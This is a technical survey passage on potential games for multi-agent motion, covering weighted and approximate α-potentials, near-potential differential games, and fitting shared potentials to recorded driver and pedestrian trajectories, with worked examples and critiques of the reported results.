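Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2017), in *Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Weighted Potential Games*, study two-player weighted potential games in which a strategy may be a whole function of time. If the payoffs are smooth, a weighted potential requires one player's cross-derivative to be a constant positive multiple of the other's. In their example of a differential game, two people invest at rates u_1 and u_2 in a shared stock of knowledge x, and player i earns x − a_i u_i² + ρ u_1 u_2 at every moment. Both value the stock equally, so the game has an exact potential and needs no rescaling. If ρ² is greater than 4a_1a_2, the game has exactly one open-loop equilibrium, even though the potential has no maximum and so the single control problem has no solution.

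### The three-agent cycle condition

Two agents have one ratio of weights to correct and one free ratio w_1/w_2 to correct it with. Three mutually coupled agents have three ratios to correct but only two free ones. The requirements are

q_12/q_21 = w_1/w_2, q_23/q_32 = w_2/w_3, q_31/q_13 = w_3/w_1.

The three right-hand sides multiply to 1, so the left-hand sides must too, which gives

q_12 q_23 q_31 = q_21 q_32 q_13.

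Conversely, if this holds and all the weights are positive, then w_1 = 1, w_2 = q_21/q_12 and w_3 = q_31/q_13 satisfy all three requirements. With more agents, the products must agree around every loop of coupled agents. If every agent interacts with every other agent, checking all groups of three is enough.

The condition fails when, for example, drone 1's cost puts twice as much weight on avoiding drone 2 as drone 2's cost puts on avoiding drone 1, and the same holds for drone 2 with drone 3 and for drone 3 with drone 1. If the smaller weight in each pair is 1, the two products are 8 and 1. Rescaling the costs can make any two of the pairs symmetric, but not all three at once.

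Suppose each driver in a queue of cars reacts only to the cars directly in front and behind, with a weight of 2 on the car in front and 1 on the car behind. These interactions form no loops, so rescaling works. The planner counts the leader's cost in full, divides the second car's by 2, the third's by 4, and so on. With ten cars, the planner divides the last car's cost by 512. The rescaling is exact, but a numerical solver that stops within ε of the minimum may leave the last car able to reduce its own cost by up to 512ε. If drivers also react to the cars two places away, again with twice the weight on the one in front, any three consecutive cars form a loop. The products of the weights in the two directions around the loop are in the ratio 2 to 1, so no rescaling works.

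### A chaser and an evader

Now let agent 2 want to get away from agent 1, with q_1 = 1 and q_2 = −1/2. Agent 2's cost is still convex in its own position because the cost of moving and the pull of its target outweigh the wish to escape. The equilibrium conditions are

3z_1 − z_2 = 1,

z_1 + 3z_2 = −2,

so the agents end at z_1 = 0.1 and z_2 = −0.7. The cross-derivatives are −2 and 1. A positive factor cannot change a sign, so no rescaling gives an exact potential.

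An ordinal potential cannot exist either, because the agents can return to where they started through moves that each lower the moving agent's cost, as in matching pennies. From (−0.2, −0.4), agent 1 moves to 0.4 and lowers its cost by 0.36, then agent 2 moves to −1 and lowers its cost by 0.18. Agent 1 then lowers its cost by another 0.36 by returning to −0.2, and agent 2 lowers its cost by another 0.18 by returning to −0.4.

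Averaging works badly here. With the average weight of 1/4, the resulting potential puts the agents at 0.4 and −0.4, where agent 2 has a cost of 0.2 and could lower it by 0.24. The equilibrium is still easy to find if the agents take turns giving their best replies, because each round divides their distance from it by 9.

### Approximate potentials

For games that rescaling cannot repair, one can keep the single function and accept an error. Guo and colleagues call Φ an α-potential function if

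|ΔJ_i − ΔΦ| ≤ α

whenever any one agent changes its strategy, whatever the others are doing. If Φ is at its minimum, then ΔΦ cannot be negative, so ΔJ_i is at least −α. No agent can gain more than α, and the minimiser is an approximate Nash equilibrium with error α. If a solver stops within ε of the minimum, the error is at most α + ε.

The definition does not supply the function. Guo and colleagues build one by generalising the line integral that recovers an exact potential from the agents' marginal costs:

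1. Choose a reference plan b_j for every agent.
2. To find the value of Φ at some other set of plans a, move all the agents from b to a together, so that at stage r each agent j uses the plan b_j + r(a_j − b_j).
3. At every stage, work out how fast each agent's cost changes because of its own movement, leaving out the effect of the others' movements.
4. Add these rates over the agents and integrate them from r = 0 to r = 1.

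In symbols,

Φ(a) = ∫₀¹ Σ_j ∂_jJ_j(b + r(a − b)) · (a_j − b_j) dr,

where ∂_jJ_j is the derivative of agent j's cost with respect to its own plan. If the cross-derivatives do not agree, the result depends on the path from b to a, and a straight line is one reasonable choice.

For the two agents with q = (1, 3) and a reference plan of standing still, the integral gives

Φ = 3z_1² + 5z_2² − 4z_1z_2 − 2z_1 + 2z_2.

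In this function, the terms that contain only one agent's position are the same as in that agent's cost. Only the coefficient of z_1z_2 is a compromise, since it is −2 in agent 1's cost and −6 in agent 2's. The table shows that this function does better than averaging the whole weight.

| Function minimised | End positions | Agent 1 could gain | Agent 2 could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential with the average weight of 2 | 0.167, −0.167 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
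| Line integral from (−1, −1) | 0.545, −0.182 | 0.223 | 0.478 |
| Line integral from (0, 0) | 0.273, −0.091 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Line integral from (0.273, −0.091) | 0.364, 0 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Potential with agent 2's cost divided by 3 | 0.333, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the reference plan, the result can be worse than simple averaging or nearly free of error. If the reference is the equilibrium, the slopes of Φ are zero there. This suggests minimising Φ, taking the result as the new reference, and repeating. For the two agents, this procedure is identical to the splitting method for solving games without a potential, and the pairs (0.273, −0.091) and (0.364, 0) are that method's first two estimates.

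The line integral also works when one agent can move another. In the game where agent 1 pushes the platform that agent 2 walks on, the line integral from standing still gives velocities of about 0.61 and −0.43, close to the equilibrium values of 1/2 and −1/2. Neither agent could gain more than 0.031 at these velocities, whereas agent 1 could gain 0.28 at the minimum of the common cost.

### How large α is

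Guo and colleagues bound the error of this construction by the asymmetry of the second derivatives,

α ≤ 4 max Σ_j |∂²J_i/∂a_i∂a_j − ∂²J_j/∂a_j∂a_i|,

where the maximum runs over the agents i and all the permitted plans, and the derivatives measure the effect of moving along such plans. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* restates the bound with a factor of 2, or of 1 if every agent is allowed to do nothing.

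In the running example, suppose each agent must end between −1 and 1. The two cross-derivatives differ by 4, and the positions are at most 1 in size, so the factor of 1 gives α ≤ 4. No other choice of Φ gives a smaller α. To see this, suppose the agents take turns moving in a four-step cycle, each going from −1 to 1 and back. The changes in the moving agents' costs add up to −16, while any Φ returns to its starting value. Each step can contribute an error of at most α, so 4α ≥ 16 and α ≥ 4.

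An α of 4 is a useless guarantee here, since the agents' costs at equilibrium are only 2/3 and 4/3. The actual gains left at the minimum of Φ were 0.003 and 0.015. α is much larger because it has to cover every change of plan from every starting point, including absurd ones such as an agent crossing the whole line to sit on the other's target. The actual gain depends only on the neighbourhood of the computed plan, and it also shrinks faster as the costs become more alike. With q = (1.9, 2.1), α falls from 4 to 0.4, but the remaining gains fall below 0.0001. The slopes of Φ differ from the slopes of each agent's cost in proportion to the asymmetry, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that difference. Solving each agent's own problem with the others' plans fixed therefore gives a much better measure of a computed plan's error than α does.

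Every game with bounded costs has an α-potential function if α is large enough. Guo and colleagues point out that if no cost exceeds M in absolute value, the function Φ = 0 works with α = 2M. Every set of plans minimises that function, so minimising it doesn't help the agents choose between plans. An α is informative only if it is small compared with the costs. For discrete-time games with finitely many states and actions, one can find the smallest possible α by solving an optimisation problem. For continuous time and continuous controls, Guo and colleagues consider this too hard and derive upper bounds instead.

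The value of α also depends on the units of the costs. For the game with q = (1, 3), the smallest α is 4, but it falls to 0 when agent 2's cost is divided by 3. It therefore makes sense to rescale first, as far as the cycle condition allows, and to use an approximate potential for the remaining asymmetry. If agent i's cost is divided by w_i and the rescaled game has error α, agent i can gain up to w_iα in its original units, so agents whose costs are divided by large constants get the weakest guarantees.

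### The network game

Guo and colleagues apply the bound to a flock of N agents who want to reach their own destinations by a deadline while staying close to one another. Agent i pays for effort, for its final distance from its destination, and for

(1/N) Σ_j q_ij (x_i − x_j)²

at every moment, where q_ij measures how strongly j's position matters to i. The dynamics are decoupled and include random disturbances. The result is

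α ≤ (C/N) max_i Σ_{j≠i} |q_ij − q_ji|,

with a constant C that does not depend on N if the other quantities in the game stay bounded. If the weights are symmetric, α is zero for any number of agents. Guo and colleagues then consider two asymmetric patterns in which the weights fall with the distance between the agents' positions in a fixed order. If q_ij = w_i e^{−|i−j|}, α shrinks like 1/N. If q_ij = w_i/|i−j|^β with β between 0 and 1, the influence of distant agents fades more slowly, and α shrinks only like 1/N^β.

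These two illustrations are weaker than they look. In both, q_ij is a constant w_i times a term that is the same for both agents. Dividing each agent's cost by its w_i gives a game with an exact potential, so one can compute an exact equilibrium for any N. The interaction also shrinks as fast as the error. With exponential weights, the sum of agent i's weights stays bounded, so after division by N the whole interaction term is of order 1/N. With power-law weights it is of order 1/N^β. An agent that ignored all the others would therefore lose an amount of the same order as the guarantee allows.

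The bound is more useful when the interaction is strong and only a little of it is asymmetric. Suppose a hundred people all give one another a weight of 1, except that each has three acquaintances with whom the weights are 1 in one direction and 2 in the other. The sum in the bound is 3, so α is at most 0.03C, while the average weight stays close to 1. The potential function is therefore a good approximation, whereas ignoring the others would cause a large error. The bound is not useful for a dense crowd where everyone gives a weight of 2 to each person ahead and 1 to each person behind. The sum is then N − 1, so the bound stays close to C however large the crowd. The cycle condition also fails, so rescaling cannot remove the asymmetry.

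Guo and colleagues also treat agents who respond to the whole population. Each agent's cost contains a common part, its own cost of control, and a function of the distribution of everyone's states and controls. This function may differ between agents. The dynamics may also differ and can depend on the distribution of states. The bound is then C/N, because one agent among N can shift the distribution only by an amount of order 1/N and so has almost no influence on the part that differs. The common part can remain large as N grows, so an agent that ignored the others could lose much more than 1/N. This makes the result stronger than the one for the two fading networks.

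### Trajectories close to those of a potential game

An α-potential controls how much an agent could gain by changing its plan. Someone who wants to predict motion may care more about how far the predicted paths are from the real ones. Varga (2024), in *On the Upper Bound of Near Potential Differential Games*, takes this approach for linear-quadratic games with feedback strategies and an infinite horizon. He compares the derivative of each agent's Hamiltonian with respect to its control with the corresponding derivative for a game that has an exact potential. If the two never differ by more than Δ, the game is a near-potential differential game. The distance between the equilibrium trajectories of the two games is then at most C(t)Δ, where C(t) depends on the system and on the elapsed time. (At the optimal controls both derivatives are zero, so one has to compare them slightly away from those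 controls.)

The bound is easy to use because it is linear in Δ, but C(t) grows quickly. It contains the number of agents, the elapsed time t, and the exponential of t times the norm of the closed-loop system matrix. If there are two agents, all the relevant norms are 1, and the matrices that determine the agents' feedback gains differ by 0.01 between the games, the bound on the trajectory error is 0.02·t·eᵗ times the size of the initial state. This is about 5% of the initial state at t = 1 and almost fifteen times the initial state at t = 5. If the state decays like e^{−t}, less than 1% of it remains at t = 5, so the bound is uninformative by then. Varga suggests dividing the time into intervals and using a smaller Δ in later ones as the trajectories settle. He proposes the method for interactions between people and machines, where people may not play an exact equilibrium anyway.

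*Identification Methods for Ordinal Potential Differential Games* (Varga, Huang and Hohmann, 2023) relaxes the condition further. It requires only that, at each moment, the derivatives of the agent's Hamiltonian and the potential's Hamiltonian with respect to each control have the same sign. Because this ordinal condition compares slopes rather than the costs of whole plans, it is closer to the Hamiltonian potentials of Dragone and colleagues than to an ordinal potential in Monderer and Shapley's sense.

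Their methods look for a quadratic cost whose minimisation reproduces the agents' equilibrium feedback rules and satisfies the sign condition. One method needs no trajectories but imposes a stricter version of the sign condition, in which the vectors that determine the agent's control and the planner's control must be positive multiples of each other. The other requires the times at which each control signal changes sign in the original game, and it allows a small violation of the optimality equation. Both start from the solution of the coupled game, so they do not save the work of finding the equilibrium. They find a single objective that describes a known equilibrium, much as the weak definition of a potential differential game permits.

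Varga and colleagues compared the two methods with an older one on a game with two agents and six states. The trajectory-free method took 0.15 seconds, and its largest trajectory error was about 2% of the affected state's peak value. The method that uses sign changes took 28 seconds and had an error of 7.7%, while the older method took 212 seconds and had an error of 7.6%.

The trajectory-free method has no solution in some games. For two agents, Varga and colleagues state the necessary condition (n + 1)/2 > m, where n is the number of states and m is the number of controls. Their second example, a vehicle with a mechanical arm steered jointly by a person and a controller, has three states and two controls and does not meet the condition. Their first example, with six states and four controls, does not meet it either, but the method gave the most accurate result there, so the condition cannot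 be strictly necessary as stated. In the vehicle example, the method that uses sign changes had an error of 0.2% without measurement noise and 31% at the highest noise level, compared with 2.6% and 60% for the older method.

### Noise, feedback and many agents

The line-integral function can be harder to minimise than an ordinary cost, because evaluating it requires the states that would result from scaling the agents' plans a down to r·a, for every r between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the problem as the control of a whole probability distribution, which in general leads to an equation in infinitely many dimensions. For the network game, they reduce this to a system of ordinary differential equations. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* obtains the same controls more simply. When the dynamics are linear, the state under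 a scaled-down plan is a simple combination of the actual state and its response to the agents' controls. Including that response in the state turns the minimisation into a standard linear-quadratic control problem.

*Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* removes the difficulty for all games with decoupled dynamics, including nonlinear ones. Its construction moves the states and controls together along a straight line from zero, as if an agent could choose both freely. The resulting function has a running cost and a terminal cost in the original states and controls, so an ordinary trajectory solver should be able to minimise it. The bound on α depends on the largest difference between the agents' cross-derivatives, the size of the agents' paths, and how far an agent can change its own path. In the running example the bound equals 4, the smallest value possible. Because the line always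 starts at zero, the function depends on where the origin of the coordinates is. The row for (−1, −1) in the table shows how much this can matter when the costs are asymmetric.

Bounding α is also harder if an agent's control affects the size of the random disturbances, as when a faster vehicle is buffeted more. The method of Guo, Li and Zhang Yufei requires the second-order response of the state to two agents' changes, and it gives no explicit bound in this case. *BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games* (Guo, Li and Zhang, 2025) uses backward stochastic differential equations, the noisy counterparts of the costate equations. These are solved backwards from known values at the final time, allowing for the noise still to come. A duality between these equations and the response of the state removes the second-order response from the calculation. The approach covers controlled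 disturbances, random coefficients and a common disturbance that affects all agents.

When agents use feedback strategies, an error can remain even in very large groups. Li and Zhang trace it to each agent's private cost of control, which another agent can change by provoking a reaction. The limiting error can be positive even if all the agents are identical.

*An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* calculates the derivatives of the agents' costs with respect to their feedback rules when the noise grows with the state and the controls. But it minimises an α-potential only over open-loop strategies. The minimiser would depend on the enlarged state, which includes the responses to the agents' controls as well as the state that the agents observe, so it would not be among the feedback strategies the game allows.

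*Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* studies agents with identical dynamics and cost functions who respond to the distribution of everyone's states and controls. As the number of agents N grows, the minimum of the α-potential function, divided by N, converges to the optimal value of a control problem for the whole population. The minimisers also converge, at least along subsequences, but the limiting controls may have to be random even if the controls in every finite game are not. If α goes to zero as N grows, the limit is a potential mean field game, which has infinitely many negligible agents and equilibria that come from a single control problem. The paper gives an example in which none of the finite games has an exact potential but the limiting game does.

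## Shared potentials fitted to observed behaviour

Deriving even an approximate potential requires explicit cost functions for the agents. A robot planning its motion among people lacks these, because nobody knows exactly how much each driver or pedestrian minds a delay or a near miss. Several groups therefore infer the potential from recordings of how people move. They assume that the recorded people played a potential game, and search for the potential whose minimum comes closest to the recorded motion.

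### A potential as an energy

Diehl, Klosek and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control*, connect this task to energy-based models, a family of probability models from machine learning. Such a model gives every possible outcome a number, its energy, and treats low-energy outcomes as likely. Let o be what an observer has seen of a scene so far, such as the agents' past positions and a map, and let u be a joint plan for all the agents. Then

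p(u | o) = exp(−E(u, o)) / Z(o),

where Z(o) is the total of exp(−E) over all joint plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Diehl and colleagues use the potential as E. They divide time into steps and compute the states from the controls, so E depends only on the plan and the observation. The most likely joint plan is then the minimum of the potential, which is an open-loop equilibrium.

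The formula also implies how each agent behaves when the others' plans are fixed. In a game with an exact potential, E and agent i's cost J_i then differ only by a term that agent i cannot influence, so the probability of its plan is proportional to exp(−J_i). Agent i usually picks a low-cost plan and sometimes a slightly worse one, as in log-linear learning. A single probability model can describe two agents who both choose this way only if J_1 − J_2 is the sum of a term that depends only on u_1 and one that depends only on u_2. This is the exact-potential condition, so fitting one energy to both agents assumes in advance that it holds.

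### Passing the error back through the optimiser

Training repeats four steps over many recorded scenes:

1. A neural network reads the observation and outputs cost parameters, such as each agent's goal and the weights on effort and proximity.
2. An optimiser minimises the potential with these parameters.
3. The program simulates the resulting plan and measures how far it lies from the recorded trajectories.
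4. It works out how a small change in each cost parameter would change that error, and adjusts the network accordingly.

The fourth step is unusual because the plan comes from a minimisation rather than a formula that can be differentiated directly. One solution is to maximise the probability of the recorded plan, which lowers its energy and raises that of other plans that are likely under the model. This usually requires sampling, since the normalising constant Z can rarely be computed. Another is to differentiate the condition that the potential has zero slope at its minimum, which works only if the optimiser has converged. Diehl and colleagues instead run a fixed number of optimiser steps and apply the chain rule through all of them.

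In the game of the two agents on a line, one can differentiate the minimum by hand. Suppose a recording shows the agents ending at 1/6 and −1/6, their targets are known to be 1 and −1, and only the weight q that both put on the gap is unknown. The potential has its minimum at ±1/(2 + 2q), so the derivative of agent 1's end position with respect to q is −1/(2(1 + q)²). A first guess of q = 1 predicts ±1/4, which is 1/12 too far from zero. The derivative there is −1/8, so raising q by 2/3 should roughly remove the error. Repeating this step gives guesses of 1.67 and 1.96, which converge to 2.

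### Forecasting traffic

Diehl and colleagues' network outputs several sets of goals, weights and starting plans for each scene because, for example, either car can end up in front after a merge. The optimiser solves one control problem per set, in parallel, and a separate part of the network estimates how likely each result is. The model thus uses the energy to find plans but not to compute their probabilities.

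They tested it on 290,735 samples of motorway ramp traffic filmed by drones, 176,583 samples of city driving from the Waymo Interactive dataset, and two simulated datasets. The fairest baseline is the same network trained to predict controls directly, without a game. On the motorway data, each model made five joint predictions, and the score was the final position error of the best one. Adding the game reduced this error from 2.63 to 2.37 metres with the simplest of three networks, and from 2.47 to 2.40 and 2.57 to 2.48 with the two stronger ones. When each vehicle was scored on its own best prediction, regardless of whether the predictions were consistent with each other, the two stronger networks did better without the game.

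The potential helps make the vehicles' predicted paths consistent with one another, but the gain over the stronger networks is only about 3%. Removing the goal terms from the potential raised the error from 2.40 to 2.64 metres, which is worse than the 2.47 metres of the network without a game. The test kept the interaction term, so it does not measure that term's contribution. Diehl and colleagues call their assumption of equal preferences for collision avoidance restrictive.

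However, they point out that an assertive driver can have a high weight on reaching the goal, and the network sets such private weights for every agent in every scene. For two agents, this has the same effect as rescaling one agent's cost, so the model can still represent a cautious driver who meets a bold one.

An earlier workshop paper, *On a Connection between Differential Games, Optimal Control, and Energy-based Models* (2023), places several older forecasting methods in the same framework. One of them, from *Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers*, requires a convex energy and had at most 25 samples per experiment. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) replaces the hand-chosen cost terms with a neural network that represents one joint cost. On a benchmark of people walking around one another, its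 method performed about as well as the policy that generated the data.

### Deep fictitious play at intersections

*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) models drivers at intersections without traffic lights. Each driver's cost has private terms for reaching a goal, driving smoothly and making progress. It also has a safety term that grows as two vehicles get closer, and grows faster if they are approaching each other quickly. The safety term is the same function for both vehicles, but driver i multiplies it by a personal weight w_i, so the game has a weighted potential.

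In fictitious play, players repeatedly give their best reply to what the others have done. In this version, a network proposes controls for all the vehicles and a weight for each driver. The vehicles then take turns minimising their own costs while the others keep their latest controls. After several rounds, the distance between the resulting trajectories and the recorded ones is the training error. Because the game has a potential function, an exact best reply never increases it. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that any limit of the procedure is an equilibrium, assuming that every best reply is unique. This assumption can fail when a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side. The proof also doesn't show that real drivers play an equilibrium of the modelled game.

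The data are 2,769 scenes from one American intersection and 1,938 from another, all from the INTERACTION dataset. Each model receives one second of motion and each vehicle's goal state, and plans the next three seconds. The table gives the average and final position errors in metres.

| Model | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep fictitious play | 0.25, 0.37 | 0.26, 0.37 |
| The same without personal weights | 0.26, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.47 |
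| The same without information on other vehicles | 0.42, 0.77 | 0.36, 0.66 |
| Energy-based potential game | 0.27, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.40 |
| GameFormer, a game-based neural network | 0.26, 0.39 | 0.27, 0.35 |
| Behaviour cloning, plain imitation | 0.47, 1.05 | 0.58, 1.16 |

Without the goals, the errors grow roughly threefold or more, and no model is best on every measure. In this setting, GameFormer has the lowest average error at the first intersection, 0.78 metres against 0.84 for deep fictitious play.

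The second row of the table compares the full model, which has a weighted potential, with the model without personal weights, which has an exact one. Both assume that the two drivers in a pair share one safety function, so the comparison does not test symmetry, although it is the closest this study comes to doing so. The final error rises by 12% and 29% when all drivers have the same weights, which is evidence that drivers differ, but not that one driver may react to another who does not react back.

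Chen and colleagues interpret a small w_i as aggressive driving because the network gives smaller weights to vehicles that move fast and accelerate hard. But the network computes the weight from that same second of motion. A driver on a clear road may go fast whatever their temperament, and a high weight on private goals would explain the speed equally well. The weights shared by all drivers stayed within 2% of their starting value of 1. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a good initial balance between the terms, but it could also mean that the error barely depends on these weights.

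### Imagined Potential Games

A planner that fits one potential to all agents still assumes that they are playing the same game. In *Distributed Multi-agent Interaction Generation with Imagined Potential Games*, Sun, Hung and colleagues (2023) instead have each agent set up its own potential game, in which it knows the others' goals but assumes that they have the same safety distance and weights as itself. The agent solves this game with iLQR, applies its own first control, and repeats. The agents don't communicate with each other.

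In the game with q_1 = 1 and q_2 = 3, suppose each agent wrongly assumes that the other has the same weight as itself. Agent 1 then heads for 1/4 and expects agent 2 to go to −1/4, but agent 2 heads for −1/8. Each imagined game has an exact potential, but the outcome (1/4, −1/8) minimises neither potential and is not the equilibrium of the real game, which is (1/3, 0). Agents who all believe that costs are symmetric can thus behave asymmetrically. In the simulations of Sun and colleagues, the agent with the larger safety distance also gives way more.

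Their main test is a hallway where only one agent can pass at a time, so one has to back up. In 20 random cases, agents using imagined games always reached their goals. Agents that planned around others without imagining cooperation succeeded 13 times, with five collisions and two deadlocks. A version that braked whenever it found no safe plan succeeded 12 times and deadlocked eight times. In *Imagined Potential Games*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the method with ORCA, a standard rule for avoiding collisions between robots. Imagined games succeeded in all 20 hallway cases and in 19 of 20 at a T-intersection, while ORCA succeeded in 14 and 11. The 2024 version had to break some deadlocks artificially, for example by making a randomly chosen agent assume that the others would stay put.

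These results show that imagined cooperation resolves conflicts, but they don't show that people reason this way. The closest link to human behaviour is one motion-captured encounter, which Sun and colleagues approximately reproduced using parameters they chose for that encounter. They acknowledge that measures such as extra travel time don't capture realism, and they consider questionnaires the most accurate test of it.

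### Several costs for the same motion

Even a perfect fit would leave the agents' costs uncertain. Suppose two agents on a line have targets of 1 and −1, and agent 1 puts no weight on the gap between them while agent 2 gives it a weight of 3. Agent 1 goes to 1/2, and agent 2's best reply is 1/10. This game has no exact or weighted potential. But a potential game has the same equilibrium if both agents put a weight of 1 on the gap and their targets are 1.4 and −0.2. That model overstates both how far agent 1 wants to go and how much it cares about the gap.

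Knowing the targets would not solve the problem if the weights on reaching them were still unknown. For agent 1, a target of 1 with a weight of 1.8 on reaching it and a weight of 1 on the gap also gives 1/2. The error matters once agent 2 behaves differently. If a robot took agent 2's place and ended one unit further to the left, the real agent 1 would stay where it is, but the fitted model predicts that it would follow by 1/3 of a unit. In traffic, the same kind of error could lead a car to expect another driver to yield when that driver won't.

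Researchers who infer costs from behaviour, a task called an inverse game, have long known about this ambiguity. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which all payoffs are zero and any behaviour is an equilibrium. Less trivial alternatives remain in linear-quadratic games, where *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) shows that many sets of cost parameters produce the same observed equilibrium, and that the recovered game may have further equilibria nobody observed. Karg, Varga and Hohmann (2024), in *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games*, therefore compute the whole set of equivalent parameters instead of picking one. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) also characterises such a set and bounds the error from having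 finitely many trajectories. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) extends the description to games with constraints, where one has to recover the multipliers as well as the costs.

The inferred costs also depend on the assumed kind of solution. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) gives separate methods for cooperative outcomes, open-loop equilibria and feedback equilibria. With symmetric pairwise costs and fixed plans, the first two can be impossible to tell apart. A team counts each pair's interaction twice, so a team with weight q on that interaction behaves like self-interested agents with weight 2q. The recorded positions of ±1/6 in the training example could come from two self-interested agents with a weight of 2 or from a team with a weight of 1.

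### A comparison on recorded drivers

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on human data. They estimated ten parameters for each of 819 vehicles, using existing trajectories from four intersections in Washington, D.C. Their game does not need a potential. Each driver has their own weight on avoiding conflicts, and only the driver behind is penalised for a short following distance.

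They compared three ways of coupling the same costs. In the first, self-interested drivers play a feedback Nash equilibrium; in the second, each driver plans against fixed predictions of the others; and in the third, all drivers minimise the sum of their costs. After separate calibration, the average errors on the training vehicles were 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres, so the fit hardly distinguishes the models. They differed more when predicting the motion of vehicles left out of the calibration, given only their routes. The error was 7.45 metres for the equilibrium model, 7.78 for independent planning and 7.77 for the summed-cost model. The equilibrium model improved on the summed-cost model by 0.42 metres for vehicles with another vehicle nearby and by 0.15 metres for the rest.

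Although the team model is not a potential model, its drivers all minimise the same sum, so the car in front adjusts its speed to help the car behind, as it would under a potential that shared the spacing term. The result is therefore some evidence against symmetry, at least in car following. This evidence is indirect because the models also differ in whether drivers anticipate reactions. The differences in accuracy were also not significant when Khakpour and colleagues gave every model the vehicles' end positions.

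The study provides much less evidence about collision avoidance, where symmetry is more plausible. For 71% of the vehicles tested with a crossing partner, changing the weight on avoiding conflicts made no noticeable difference to the fit. The recorded vehicles kept well apart, with a median predicted separation of 9 to 13 metres, whereas the conflict term acts only within about 3 metres. In simulations with much tighter encounters, raising the same weight from 10 to 1,000 reduced the share that ended in a collision from 48% to 12%. Ordinary traffic recordings can therefore be insufficient to determine the most safety-relevant parameter, or whether two drivers share it.

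### Designs that could separate the explanations

None of these studies fits the same interaction costs to the same people both with and without the symmetry condition. Hu and colleagues' traffic model allows unequal weights, but they take the weights as given instead of estimating them. A direct comparison would use identical private terms in both models and score them on encounters not used to fit either one.

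When two drivers meet, unequal weights alone do not rule out a potential, because rescaling makes them equal. The comparison needs encounters where rescaling cannot remove the difference, such as one-sided following or two drivers who start to react at different distances. Groups of three drivers who all interact are also informative, because a potential requires their weights to satisfy the cycle condition. Fitting a model with a free weight for every ordered pair would show whether they do.

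Experiments could reveal more than recordings because they can vary one person's behaviour independently of the other's. The derivative test for an exact potential compares how each person's incentives change when the other moves, and such experiments can estimate these changes. In a driving simulator, a programmed car could take each driver's place in turn and arrive slightly earlier or later, at random, and the experimenter could measure how far the remaining driver adjusts. In the example with the indifferent agent, when the other agent moves by one unit, agent 1 does not move and agent 2 moves by 3/5, whereas the symmetric model predicts that each moves by 1/3. Simulators can also stage near misses that would be too rare or too dangerous on the road.

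Each participant should also drive alone, because this shows how they trade speed against comfort. Fixing those private terms removes much of the freedom that lets a symmetric model reproduce the behaviour of a one-sided one. Recording several encounters from different starting points further narrows the range of possible models. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) studies how many such trajectories an observer needs in games with very large populations. Comparing how cautious two people are also requires a common unit, such as the seconds of delay each accepts for an extra metre of distance.

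Before fitting human data, researchers can test their method on simulated agents whose costs they know. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), which estimates separate weights for each player, starts with synthetic interactions and then moves to simulated traffic. To test a method that fits potentials, researchers could generate data from agents with one-sided costs, fit a symmetric model, and see whether its prediction error reveals the mismatch. If the error is low even then, a low error on human data is no evidence that people's costs are symmetric.
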